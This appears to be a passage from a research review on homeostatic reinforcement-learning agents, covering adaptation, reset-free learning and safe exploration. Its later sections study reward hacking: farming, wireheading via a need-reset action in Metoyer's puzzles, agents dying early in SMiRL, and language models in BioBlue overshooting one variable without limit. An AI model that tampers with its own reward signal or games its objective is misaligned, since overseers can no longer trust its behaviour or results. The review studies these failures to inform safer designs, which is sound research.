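Low energy raises an agent's own drive by 2.94. A Possessor with high energy that passes its food has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, so passing raises its own expected drive by 0.29. If the Partner has low energy, passing also removes 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 from the coupled drive, where 0.5 is the weight on the Partner's drive. Looking one step ahead, passing food to a low-energy Partner lowers the Possessor's expected coupled drive whenever that weight is above 0.1, so an agent without coupling never benefits from passing.

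Yoshida and Man trained Possessors with and without coupling, and with and without a view of the Partner's energy. Only coupled Possessors kept both agents alive for long periods. Coupled Possessors that could observe the Partner's energy passed food mainly when it was low, while those that could not passed food often and indiscriminately.

The same pattern held when the Possessor had to carry food along a five-cell corridor, and in an open field where both agents could move and forage. In the field, an agent could not move if its energy fell below −0.7, and random accidents could push either agent below that level. A coupled agent would fetch food for an immobilised partner and get it moving again.

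Uncoupled agents in the field did not learn to help, although both ran on the same network weights and so each would have returned any help the other learned to give. Accidents had a 0.0005 chance of occurring at each step, so an agent's own next accident was about 2,000 steps away on average. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward that distant to about two billionths of its full weight.

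## Adapting when the environment or the body changes

The homeostat could start a new search whenever a change in its wiring or surroundings pushed a magnet past its limit. Most deep homeostatic agents instead learn over many simulated lives, and then researchers freeze the network's parameters and test it. Two exceptions are Di Paolo's robots, which recovered from inverted vision, and Dulberg's agents, which were still learning when one of their levels jumped.

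### What a frozen policy does

An agent with a frozen policy still responds to what it senses, but always by the same rule. If food and poison in Yoshida's grid exchanged appearances after training, the agent would keep eating whatever looked like food. Each dose of poison halves its chance of surviving the step, so after two meals its chance of being alive would be less than one in four. Its battery would also run down, making it eat more. The four-legged animals made a similar but milder mistake when they kept collecting blue balls that no longer held much of the blue nutrient.

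Whether an agent can find a resource that has moved depends on how it locates the resource. The four-legged animal detects nearby food, so it can walk to a ball in a new place. Laurencon's agents receive their own coordinates and learned where each resource lay, so a copy that had stopped learning would return to the old spot.

A weak leg is a harder case because the policy would keep sending torques that suited four equal legs. Posture and joint readings might help it correct some of the stumbling, but only in ways it learned during training. If the animal limped at half its usual speed, it would lose twice as much of both nutrients on the way to each meal.

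Gradient learning is slow compared with starvation, so an agent that keeps learning after a change may still die before it adapts. Without food, the four-legged animal lasts about 6,700 steps, but relearning to walk would take 1.5 million steps even if it needed only a hundredth of its original training.

An agent can also lose the ability to relearn because of its training schedule. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) changed the physics of a pole-balancing task after 500 episodes. By then the PPO agent's learning rate had decayed to 0.00001, and it never recovered. Another agent, which raised its learning rate when its prediction errors grew, failed for a few episodes, then recovered after the rate rose to about 0.0018. This is close to Ashby's ultrastability, except that a surge of error triggers the change instead of a relay. But the agent regulated its learning signals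 rather than a bodily need, and a PPO agent with a constant learning rate would have been a fairer comparison.

### Adapting without changing the parameters

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes the version that Wang and colleagues developed with recurrent networks. Policy gradients slowly change the network's parameters over many tasks with a common structure. The network's recurrent activity changes at every step and can store what the agent has just learned, so the agent can keep adapting after training even if its parameters stay fixed.

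There is evidence of a similar division in animals. In a 2023 study by Hattori and colleagues, the rewarded choice repeatedly switched back and forth. The animals relied on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex to learn across sessions, and on the activity circulating there to learn within a session.

To prepare an agent for the food-and-poison swap, a designer could pick which object is food at random at the start of each training life. A policy that always prefers the same object would then fail in about half its lives. Training would favour a policy that tries an object and uses the effect on the agent's body to guide the next choice. What the agent learned about which object raised its energy would be held only in the network's activity, so it would start each life without that knowledge.

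At each step, Wang's agents receive an observation, their own last action and the last reward. Horibe and Yoshida match the observation to a homeostatic agent's sensing of the outside world, the last action to its sensing of its body's movement, and the last reward to interoception. Interoception can replace the reward input because the drive-reduction reward depends only on internal state, so an agent that remembers its previous energy reading can work out the reward from that reading and the current one.

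The change in energy is a clearer signal for finding food than the reward is, since a meal eaten at the set point earns a negative reward but still raises energy, which shows where the food is.

### Three places to look for food

Yoshida tested this idea in 2025 with a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with uncertain outcomes. At each step the agent could try one of three arms or rest. One arm held food and delivered it 90% of the time, while the others never did. The food had a 1% chance of moving at each step, so it would move about 20 times in a full life of 2,000 steps. The agent died if its energy went more than 1 unit above or below the set point. Every action except resting carried a small penalty.

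Each step used 0.05 units of energy and each meal supplied 0.12, so an agent had to eat on about 42% of steps. Choosing arms at random would yield food on only 30% of steps. An agent that always chose the same arm would do well until the food moved, then starve within 20 steps if it had been at its set point.

The proposed agent used a recurrent LSTM layer and was trained with PPO. It received its last action and either its latest energy reading or its latest four. Yoshida compared it with a simple homeostatic agent that received only its current energy level, and with a conventional meta-learning agent that also received the reward. At intervals during training, Yoshida fixed the parameters and measured how long each agent survived.

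Averaged over 20 trials, the simple agent did not survive long. It lasted only when the food happened to stay at one arm. The conventional meta-learning agent quickly reached the maximum lifespan. The proposed agents outlived the simple one with either number of readings, and did better with four. Yoshida suggests that the extra readings make the reward easier to recover. In Yoshida's recorded example, the agent changed arms when the food moved and kept its energy under control.

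The result shows that a homeostatic agent can follow moving food with frozen parameters and no reward input. It is less clear how much the recurrent layer contributed. An agent that repeated the last arm if its energy rose, and otherwise tried another, would find food on about 74% of tries. It would need almost no memory, only the last action and two energy readings, which the agent with four readings received as direct inputs. Yoshida didn't test an agent that had these inputs but no recurrent layer.

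A longer memory would allow better choices. If the agent is certain where the food is and then misses once, there is only a 9% chance that the food has moved, because even the correct arm fails one time in ten. The chance rises to 53% after a second miss in a row and 92% after a third. If the food is equally likely to have moved to either of the other arms, the agent should stay after two misses and switch after three. This requires keeping count, which is the kind of task a recurrent network can learn, though long survival alone doesn't show that Yoshida's agent learned it.

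The agent also practised the same kind of change throughout training. The experiment gives no evidence that it could cope if all three arms stopped working and food appeared somewhere else. Ashby's machine adapted to a glass fibre that Ashby had never planned for, though its blind search could take a long time. The recurrent agent adapts much faster to the kind of change it has practised.

### Does an agent that survives need a model of its world?

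Horibe and Yoshida go further than that experiment with a hypothesis about curiosity and world models. They start from the idea that the most basic goal of a living thing is to avoid death. A "mortal agent" would explore because exploring helps it survive, whereas researchers usually make agents curious by rewarding novelty directly. The agent's world model would be implicit, meaning that its network would represent how the surroundings behave without being trained to do so.

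Horibe and Yoshida support the world model by citing Wang's work, where agents trained without an explicit model behaved as though they were using one. In the bandit, such behaviour might mean going straight to the third arm after ruling out the other two. Horibe and Yoshida call their architecture hypothetical in the abstract and report no experiment. Yoshida's later bandit experiment tested whether the agent could adapt and search for food, but not whether it had a world model or curiosity that goes beyond finding the next meal.

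The claim recalls the good regulator theorem, a famous result in cybernetics. Conant and Ashby stated it in the title of their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If the title were right, every agent that kept itself alive would have to model its world.

The proof establishes much less, because it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex" and uses "model" to mean a mapping from states of the system to states of the regulator, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. A table that pairs each state with a response could qualify as a model, even if it predicted nothing. John Wentworth offered a repaired proof in *fixing the good regulator theorem*. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the mapping definition fits even systems that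 don't use a model, so the theorem provides no evidence for internal models.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which also covers agents that regulate their own bodies and can't observe everything around them. Let $x$ be the agent's internal state and $y$ the state of its environment. Suppose there is a set $R$ of pairs $(x,y)$ in which all is well and which the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then attribute to the agent, in state $x$, the belief that the environment is in one of the states

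$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}$$

According to the theorem, these attributed beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, and always imply that its goal is being met.

In a simpler bandit, the food never moves and the correct arm always provides it. After an agent misses at arm A and its internal state records this, the attributed belief $\psi(x)$ contains the two remaining possibilities, B and C. If the agent then misses at B and remembers both failures, only C remains. This belief is useful because it tracks where the food could be.

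But the theorem applies equally to a doorstop, which is Virgo and colleagues' own example. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, and it counts as having only a trivial model. The theorem therefore can't show whether a particular network has learned anything about its surroundings. It also doesn't strictly cover Yoshida's bandit, because it assumes that nothing happens by chance. With a 90% chance of reward, even the best agent could die after a run of misses.

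Researchers could test this more directly by trying to read the food's location from the network's activity, then altering that activity to see whether the agent changes arms. The ForageWorld agents needed explicit training to represent their position, so the answer can't be assumed.

### Learning with only one life

In all these simulations, an agent that dies restarts with its reserves restored. A homeostatic controller has run on a physical robot, but a real machine that fails may not be able to restart this way.

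Resets also help agents that aren't in danger, because they repeatedly return the agent to varied or convenient starting points. When *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) removed timed resets but kept those that follow a fall, learning could still fail. In *CRONOS* (2026), which trained robot arms, restoring the scene less often made learning less efficient. Returning just the arm to its usual pose between tasks, which needs no human help, recovered part of the loss. This reset raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points when scene resets were frequent and by 10 when they were rare.

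In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) report a strong result on learning without resets. They trained a real one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around an indoor track. When it hit a wall, a fixed controller backed it away and driving resumed. Learning and control both ran on a small onboard computer. The network had about 40,000 parameters, close to the size of the four-legged animal's network.

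ReBound's main change is to how the agent values a collision. Standard methods treat a collision as the end of the episode, so all later reward counts as zero. ReBound counts the reward after recovery, discounted by the time lost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a recovery of 38 steps, about two seconds, the agent keeps 68% of the value of driving on. In real-track tests that allowed recoveries, the car averaged 2.00 metres per second, compared with 1.36 for the standard method.

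Honda and colleagues trained each method only once on that track, so some of the difference may be luck. The car was also not a homeostatic agent. It was rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions, and people changed its batteries, which a homeostatic robot would have to do for itself.

ReBound assumes that the car can recover from every collision. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) studies permanent failures. If an agent has a chance $\varepsilon$ of entering an inescapable state at each step, its chance of avoiding such states for $t$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. At a risk of one in 10,000 per step, the agent has about a one in 400 chance of avoiding them for 60,000 steps.

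In one simulation, a robot arm had to push an object towards targets near the edge of a table. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of trials that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets, but stayed at zero for agents with resets. When the researchers put a shelf within reach below the edge, the object fell just as often, but the arm could always retrieve it. So the agents without resets had failed because they couldn't recover the object, not because the task was too difficult. These agents had no internal needs, but death is likewise a state that a homeostatic agent cannot leave.

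### Keeping exploration safe

One response is to avoid fatal states while learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a cautious policy that is already safe, along with a budget $d$ for the total cost of dangerous events. The agent may try a new action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. Ignoring discounting, it may take an action with an estimated cost of 3, but an estimate of 5 hands control to the cautious policy. To make the estimate pessimistic, the method trains several models of the world and adds to the cost where they disagree.

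Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three obstacles. Over five runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout learning. This is impressive for learning on hardware, but again the task was not homeostatic, and the experimenters still reset the car between episodes.

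The budget also limits expected cost over an episode, so an agent could respect it and still have an occasional disaster. A homeostatic agent would need a limit on every state it enters, because entering a single fatal state would kill it. It would also need some knowledge to start from. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some prior knowledge of how the world responds. A newborn four-legged animal with random parameters has no cautious policy to fall back on.

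### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An agent that survives and keeps learning may also get worse at learning, as neural networks often do when training goes on. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause is still unknown. Some remedies reset neurons that have become inactive or contribute little. Another keeps several networks and resets one at a time.

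In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tested such remedies on three simulated control tasks with noisy observations and actions. On the two harder tasks, the remedies made learning more robust, and their advantage grew as observations became noisier. But in the most difficult noisy settings, unstable value estimates did more harm than gradual loss of plasticity. The agents weren't homeostatic, though a homeostatic robot would also have noisy senses.

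The speed of change probably matters too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly switched tasks abruptly, and finds that blending one task into the next largely prevents the loss of plasticity. On that evidence, a network should lose less plasticity when a joint wears slowly than when food and poison suddenly swap places.

Resetting part of a network is also riskier for an agent with only one life. If the reset impairs its ability to walk, the agent has to relearn it before its reserves run out. Keeping a second network in control during the repair would reduce that risk but would require more computation.

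Adapting can also make an agent forget something it still needs. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Mars rover whose parts gradually degrade, and says it is unclear whether an agent that adapts to such changes will reliably remember its safety constraints. The homeostat had the same weakness, because each new setting replaced the last.

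## Satisfying the internal signal without doing the task

The rewards described so far assume that an agent has an accurate reading of its own internal state. Animals don't always have one. When taste stands in for the effects of digestion, as Keramati and Gutkin propose, the reward for a meal is

$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_t+\hat K_t)$$

where $\hat K_t$ is the change in internal state that the taste predicts. The body itself changes by the true amount, $K_t$. Their proof that seeking reward keeps the animal near its set point holds only if the prediction is right on average.

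Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories. Suppose drive is the squared deviation from an energy set point, an animal is 3 units short, and a mouthful of saccharin tastes like a meal of 1 unit. The animal gets a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, but its shortage stays at 3, so the next mouthful brings another 5. Three real meals would bring 5, 3 and 1, and a fourth would bring −1. The animal could keep getting this reward from saccharin until it starved, unless it learned to correct its estimate of saccharin's energy content, which Keramati and Gutkin think is possible.

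They model overeating differently, by adding a bonus $T$ for very palatable food that doesn't depend on drive:

$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)+T$$

When drive is the squared deviation from the set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/2K$, or as making the animal underestimate its reserves by that amount. If a meal supplies 1 unit and $T$ is 4, the animal eats as though its set point were 2 units higher. At its true set point, another meal raises its drive by 1 but brings a bonus of 4. In the simulations, agents began 50 units below the set point. With ordinary food they settled at the set point, but with palatable food of the same nutritional content they settled above it and ate more in total.

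### Farming, wireheading and the case for bounded rewards

Artificial agents can exploit a reward in similar ways. Farming means repeating a cycle of actions that keeps producing reward. For example, an agent that gets a point for picking up a key might repeatedly drop it and pick it up again. Wireheading means changing the signal itself. A robot that could write "full" to its own battery gauge would get the reward for recharging without recharging, and its battery would then run out. The saccharin example is closer to farming, because the animal repeats an action and does not change its sense of taste.

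One argument for homeostatic goals is that they give an agent less to gain from such tricks. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that bounded goals weaken the incentive for extreme actions. Unlike an agent rewarded for every drink, a homeostatic agent has no reason to secure more water than it needs, and too much water harms the need it was meant to meet. Pihlakas adds that balancing several such goals is a further safeguard.

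For the drive-reduction reward, there is a strict limit on what any trick can earn. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the undiscounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le D_0$$

because the intermediate drives cancel and the final drive can't be negative. The discounted total has the same limit. An agent that starts with a drive of 0.40 can therefore collect at most 0.40, whatever it does.

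The cap also holds if the agent can reset its needs, since a reset only sets one of the drives in the sum to zero. It fails for saccharin, where the reward doesn't match any change in the actual drive, and for the palatability bonus, which the agent gets with every meal.

### An agent that can reset its needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this cap protects an agent in practice, using small grid puzzles from the MiniGrid collection. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps.

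Metoyer gave the agent three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each runs from 0 (satisfied) to 1 and starts at 0.5, so with squared deviations the starting drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The needs grow at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object lowers the need to grasp by up to 1, and changing a door's state does the same for the need to open. The agent also gets a separate reward of nearly 1 for solving the puzzle quickly. Metoyer trained the agent with PPO on the sum of the two rewards for two million steps per run.

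One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in half of the comparison Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. A run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

| Puzzle and setting | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow needs, errors rescaled | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, slow needs, errors not rescaled | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
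| DoorKey, fast needs, errors rescaled | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, errors not rescaled | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow needs, errors rescaled | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Slow needs take 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1, and fast needs take 40. Rescaling, a common step in PPO, gives the errors in each small batch a standard average and spread. Across the four DoorKey settings, 2 of 80 runs solved the puzzle with the reset and 71 of 80 solved it without the reset.

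The agents' choices stayed close to random, and they used the reset on 6% to 27% of their steps, compared with 14% expected by chance. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their needs stayed low throughout, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from the needs.

### The best policy still solves the puzzle

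An agent that fails the puzzle gets no task reward, so its total can't exceed 0.75. A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps to solve. An agent that pressed the reset once and then went straight to solving the puzzle would get 0.75 for the press and about 0.82 for the task, after discounting at 0.99 per step. Its total would be about twice the most an agent can get by failing, even after a small penalty for needs that grow back on the way.

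Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each puzzle. At every growth rate used in training, each layout had a solution with a total reward above the 0.75 cap. The margin was smallest in DoorKey when needs filled in only 20 steps. There, the shortest solution did not exceed the cap on 35 layouts, but dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way raised the total above it. In a simplified grid, the best policy pressed the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, and the reset added at most 0.05 to its total reward.

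PPO therefore failed to learn a policy that would have earned much more reward. This differs from most wireheading, where the exploit earns the most reward. The check is limited because Metoyer made it after the experiments and it assumes an agent that sees the whole layout, while the trained agents saw only a 7 by 7 window.

This may be partly because the reset removes useful guidance. Normally, picking up the key when the need to grasp is at 0.5 gives a reward of 0.25. Ten steps after a reset, a slow-growing need has reached only about 0.06, so the same pick-up gives about 0.004. The agent then has to find the goal with almost no guidance from its needs.

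But that would make the agent no worse off than one without needs, and it did worse. With rescaling on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs on the task reward alone, compared with 1 of 20 when it also had slow needs and a reset. Metoyer suggests that the small, frequent rewards for pressing overwhelm the rare reward for reaching the goal. An agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a full episode, so it already gets nearly all the reward the needs can provide and mostly learns when to press. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, but it fits the training logs, in which nearly every agent reached the goal at some point but few learned to do so reliably.

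### Charging for the reset

A small price on each press was enough to prevent the failure. Metoyer tried four prices in DoorKey with slow needs and rescaling.

| Price per press | Runs that solved the puzzle | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

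In the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, so the behaviour changed somewhere near the point where pressing stopped being worthwhile. The penalty also affects how much an agent loses by pressing at random. An agent that presses on one step in seven loses about 0.14 per episode, after discounting, when the penalty is 0.01. When the penalty is 0.1, it loses 1.4, which is nearly twice the most it could gain by meeting its needs.

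Metoyer had predicted that with a penalty of 0.1, 17 of 20 agents would keep pressing and only 3 would solve the puzzle. Instead, 7 kept pressing and all 20 solved it, though they learned more slowly than agents without a reset. Designers may therefore not need to make tampering impossible if they can penalize it, at least when the penalty is well above what the agent gains by tampering. But they have to know which action is tampering, which was easy here because Metoyer had built it in.

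### Farming, exploration and other failed predictions

Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before running the experiments, and 9 of them failed. Several concerned farming, which Metoyer studied in agents without the reset.

In DoorKey with rescaling, more agents farmed when their needs filled faster. No agent farmed when the needs took 160 steps to fill, 9 of 20 did at 40 steps, and 18 of 20 did at 30. The farmers repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, which kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. Their total reward from needs was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, so farming was a bad strategy even for satisfying the needs. Metoyer suspected that agents started farming before they had discovered the goal. But starting them in the goal's room early in training did not reduce farming, with 10 of 20 agents farming instead of 9.

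When Metoyer turned rescaling off, no agent with bounded needs farmed. Metoyer had predicted that 12 of 20 agents with the fastest needs would farm in KeyCorridor, but none did. Agents there picked up the key repeatedly early in training but stopped as they learned the puzzle.

In Metoyer's comparison, agents that had only a need to explore solved DoorKey less often than agents with a standard novelty bonus, which bears on the hope that needs will make an agent curious. The bonus shrinks each time the same view reappears within an episode. Agents with the bonus solved DoorKey in 17 of 20 runs. Agents with the need solved it in 11 runs when the need grew very slowly and in none when it took 160 steps to fill. On a larger grid, the counts were 8, 6 and 0, in the same order.

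Needs that grew back didn't speed up learning either. Agents whose needs grew slowly first solved the puzzle after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. The advantage of the full set of needs in DoorKey came mainly from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which Metoyer had chosen to reward because those actions lead to the goal. These results suggest that adding a need for novelty is a poor substitute for an ordinary novelty bonus. They don't refute Horibe and Yoshida's hypothesis that curiosity can arise from the need to survive, since Metoyer's agents could not die.

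### How much protection the cap gives

Supporters of bounded rewards can point to one of Metoyer's control experiments. With rescaling off, agents that got a fixed bonus for every pick-up farmed it in all 20 runs, at about 297 pick-ups per episode, for a total of about 77. None of the agents with bounded needs farmed under the same conditions. As supporters say, the cap removes the incentive to farm by making endless repetition worthless.

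Metoyer can argue that removing the incentive isn't enough, because a learning algorithm follows whatever its early experience happens to reinforce. A signal worth at most 0.75 stopped PPO from learning tasks it could otherwise solve. However, the evidence comes from one algorithm on two small puzzles, with largely fixed settings. The setting that controls how strongly PPO favours random behaviour could matter a great deal for agents whose policies stayed almost random.

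The experiment also added a task reward to the needs, and the finding that the best policy solves the puzzle depends on that reward. Most of the agents in earlier sections have little or no reward apart from their needs. Suppose the four-legged animal could take an action that set both nutrient readings to the set point while its real reserves kept falling. If it took that action at every step, it would earn reward equal to its whole starting drive almost at once and lose none of it later. No policy could earn more from the needs, so repeating the action would be the best policy even though the animal would starve.

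Even death wouldn't count against it, because the drive-reduction reward treats death like an endless life at the final reading, which would be perfect. The cap limits how much an agent can gain by tampering, but it gives no protection when tampering is the easiest way to reach the cap. (In Metoyer's puzzles the needs were only numbers, with no body behind them that could starve.)

### Can learners hold a variable within bounds?

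The argument for bounded goals also depends on agents learning to pursue them. Pihlakas built eight main benchmarks to test this and related abilities in a small grid, where the agent can move within 5 by 5 cells. In some, the agent has to keep food, or food and drink, between an upper and a lower limit. Others add gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit, or a second agent that needs the same food.

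Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms, including PPO and DQN, for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, and compared them with one agent that acted at random and another that followed hand-written rules.

| Benchmark, with changing layouts | Random | DQN | PPO | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect as much food as possible | 0.85 | about 19.9 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 19.9 |
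| Keep food within limits | −90.8 | −90.7 to −91.6 | about −92.3 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and drink within limits | −181.8 | −182.1 to −184.4 | about −184.6 | 16.1 |

DQN collected food almost perfectly when more was always better, but did no better than chance when it had to stop at the right level. Pihlakas designed the benchmarks partly to catch agents that maximise a bounded goal without limit, but the scores may instead come from agents neglecting their needs. When the layout stayed the same, several versions of A2C, the third algorithm, scored exactly −92.75 with one need or −185.50 with two. GPT-4o mini, a language model, got the same two scores in changing layouts. Walking to food would take longer in some layouts than in others and so change the score, which suggests these agents probably never ate.

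Yoshida's agents learned to regulate one or two needs, some of them with PPO, so standard algorithms can learn this under other conditions. Pihlakas also expects that agents can't game the scores in these environments, because the scoring combines several goals and gives diminishing returns. Metoyer's results don't directly contradict this, since none of the benchmarks lets an agent reset its own needs, but they show that a learner can do badly even when cheating wouldn't raise its score.

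*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on a simpler task without a grid. The model was told the current level of a variable and its target, and chose how much to consume at each step while random changes pushed the level up or down. After each step it saw its reward, which fell if it overshot the target. Each task was run for ten trials of 100 steps.

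Both models mostly managed a single variable. With two independent variables, they often began well and then drove one far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 287 units above the target for the second variable by step 28. From step 31 it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25. It was still raising the amount near the end, when it consumed 325 units in a single step, and it finished almost 11,000 units above the target. At the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, it kept the other variable within about 10 units of its target.

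They describe this as a reversion to unlimited maximisation of a single goal, and suggest that training methods which assume more is better may be responsible. They also suggest that the model copies the pattern of its own recent actions, which remain in its message history. This second explanation fits the trial at least as well, since the amounts rose by a regular 5 units while the model continued to correct the other variable. Hiding the earlier actions and showing only the current levels would help to distinguish the two explanations.

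Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected failures and give no overall failure rate. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta defend this choice in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, arguing that averages hide the pattern. Failures begin at different steps and affect different variables, so they partly cancel out when combined, and the successful trials obscure them further. That is a good reason to publish individual trials, but a count of failed trials would still have been useful. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

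*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) proposes a harder test that would require a model to keep variables such as energy and temperature stable by resting or finding food, even when this conflicted with an outside task. It reports no results. Such a test would have to score the outside task separately, because Metoyer's agents would score very well on internal stability alone.

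## What the designer still has to supply

In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues write that a homeostatic agent can learn to meet several needs without a reward system defined outside its body. But in a simulation, the designer also defines the body. The table lists what the designers of two earlier agents chose by hand.

| Choice | Agent in the 3 × 3 grid | Four-legged animal |
|---|---|---|
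| Essential variables | One battery level | Two nutrient levels |
| Set point | 60 out of 100 | 0 for each nutrient |
| Survival curve or drive | Bell curve around 60, halved after poison | Sum of squared deviations |
| Effect of food and time | +5 per item, −1 per step | +0.1 per item, −0.00015 per step |
| World | Food and poison a few cells away | Walled arena with ten items of each food |

The designer still saves real work by specifying what the body needs, because the learner has to discover from experience most of how to meet those needs.

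But the agent can behave badly if the designer leaves a variable off the list. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection that raises body temperature, where the fever helps the body recover. Suppose the fever adds 1 to the drive for 10 steps and ends an infection that would have added 0.5 for 100 steps. Ignoring discounting, the fever adds 10 in total and prevents 50, so the agent should accept it. If the designer included temperature but forgot the infection, the drive would reflect only the fever's 10, and the agent would learn to cool itself while the infection spread.

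*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* argues that homeostatic variables aren't arbitrary, because an agent's viability depends on them. That is true of a real animal, but the simulated animal dies at −1 only because its designers ended the episode there. Designers still have to make such choices under newer proposals such as *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which requires someone to define the internal environment and how it interacts with the rest of the system.

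### Learning what is normal

One way to avoid choosing a set point is to let the agent learn what is normal and seek it. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave an agent a statistical model of the states it had been in during the current episode. The agent gets more reward for states that the model rates as likely:

$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $\theta_{t-1}$ are the model's parameters, fitted to the earlier states. The negative of this reward is the agent's surprise. The average surprise is an upper bound on the entropy of the states the agent visits, where entropy measures how varied and unpredictable those states are.

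When the model is a separate normal distribution for each variable, the reward looks much like a drive. Up to a constant, it is

$$r=-\sum_i\left(\log\sigma_i+\frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The mean so far, $\mu_i$, replaces the set point. The standard deviation $\sigma_i$ sets the weight, so the penalty for a deviation of 2 is 2 when $\sigma_i$ is 1 and 8 when it is 0.5. The designer doesn't choose either number, but the agent's set point becomes whatever it is used to. If the four-legged animal had spent most of an episode near starvation, with its energy around −0.8, this reward would at first penalise it for recovering.

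In Tetris, the model records how often a block has occupied each cell of the board. If a cell has been full on 10% of steps, finding it empty adds 0.11 to the agent's surprise and finding it full adds 2.3. The agent therefore minimises surprise by keeping the board nearly empty, which requires clearing rows. On a small 4-by-10 board with three-square pieces, it learned to play almost perfectly, about as well as an agent trained on a penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores fell as training went on. Surprise-minimising agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and simulated humanoids learned to fall less often at the edge of a cliff.

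All of these worlds become disordered unless the agent acts. Berseth and colleagues chose them for that reason, and expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games, which lack this property. The designer no longer chooses a set point but still has to choose a suitable world and decide what the agent observes, which determines what can surprise it.

Berseth and colleagues, whose reward was inspired by the way organisms persist, also had to stop their agents from ending episodes early. In Doom, the agents learned to die as soon as possible because each new episode began in a similar state. The researchers made them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents quickly stacked pieces in one tower and lost, so the researchers cleared the board after each loss and let the episode continue. The reward in Tetris is never positive, so losing early also ended a series of penalties, just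 as death does for an agent penalized for its drive.

### The dark room

A well-known objection is that an agent whose goal is to minimise surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there, because nowhere is less surprising. Thornton, Friston and Clark debated this in a 2012 dialogue, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston's free-energy principle holds that all organisms keep surprise low.

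Friston replies that surprise depends on what an agent expects. A dark room has low $H(s)$, the entropy of the sensations alone, but an organism minimises $H(s\mid m)$, its average surprise given its model $m$ of the world. An animal that expects light and company will find the room surprising and leave, but some cave animals have evolved to expect darkness, so they stay. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that natural selection can supply such expectations, including an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar.

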